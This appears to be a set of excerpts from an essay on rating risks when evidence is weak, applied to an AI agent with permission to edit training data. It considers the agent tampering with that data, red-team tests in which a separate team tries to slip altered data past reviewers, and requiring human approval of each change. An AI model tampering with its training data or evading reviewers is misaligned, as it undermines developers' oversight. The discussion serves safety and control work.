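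A manager can do more with this than with a single "weak". Planting another 500 files would add little, because it is doubtful whether the files resemble what a clever agent would do. A better test would be for a separate team, perhaps with its own AI agent, to try to get altered data past the reviewers. The evidence about the agent's aims is unlikely to improve soon, so the manager should look for a safeguard that works whatever those aims are.

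Aven suggests asking three questions about anything that contributes to a risk: how sensitive the risk is to it, to what extent it is present, and how strong the knowledge behind those two answers is. The agent's permission to edit training data is a concern on the first two questions, because tampering is much harder without it and the agent has it every day. The developer can also check and change this permission, unlike the agent's aims.

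With a separate label, Anthropic could have kept its "very low" rating in August and reported weaker knowledge instead.

These proposals also have problems. Goerlandt and Reniers average the ratings for some kinds of evidence, although the ratings are ordinal. They count a judgment as strong if more than 75% of peers support it, but peers may agree only because they rely on the same source, as some of the ammonia teams apparently did. If the evidence on most unprecedented AI failures is weak, the label will do little to distinguish one failure from another.

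The disagreement with Talbot is smaller than it looks, because one of Talbot's example charts uses symbol size to show how confident the assessors are in each rating. Hubbard's wide ranges convey some of the same information, but a range can also be wrong, and someone still has to judge the evidence behind it.

Goerlandt and Reniers note that decision-makers may reasonably add protection when evidence is poor. Here, the developer could require a person to approve every change the agent makes to the training data, and relax the rule only after reviewers had caught a determined team trying to fool them.
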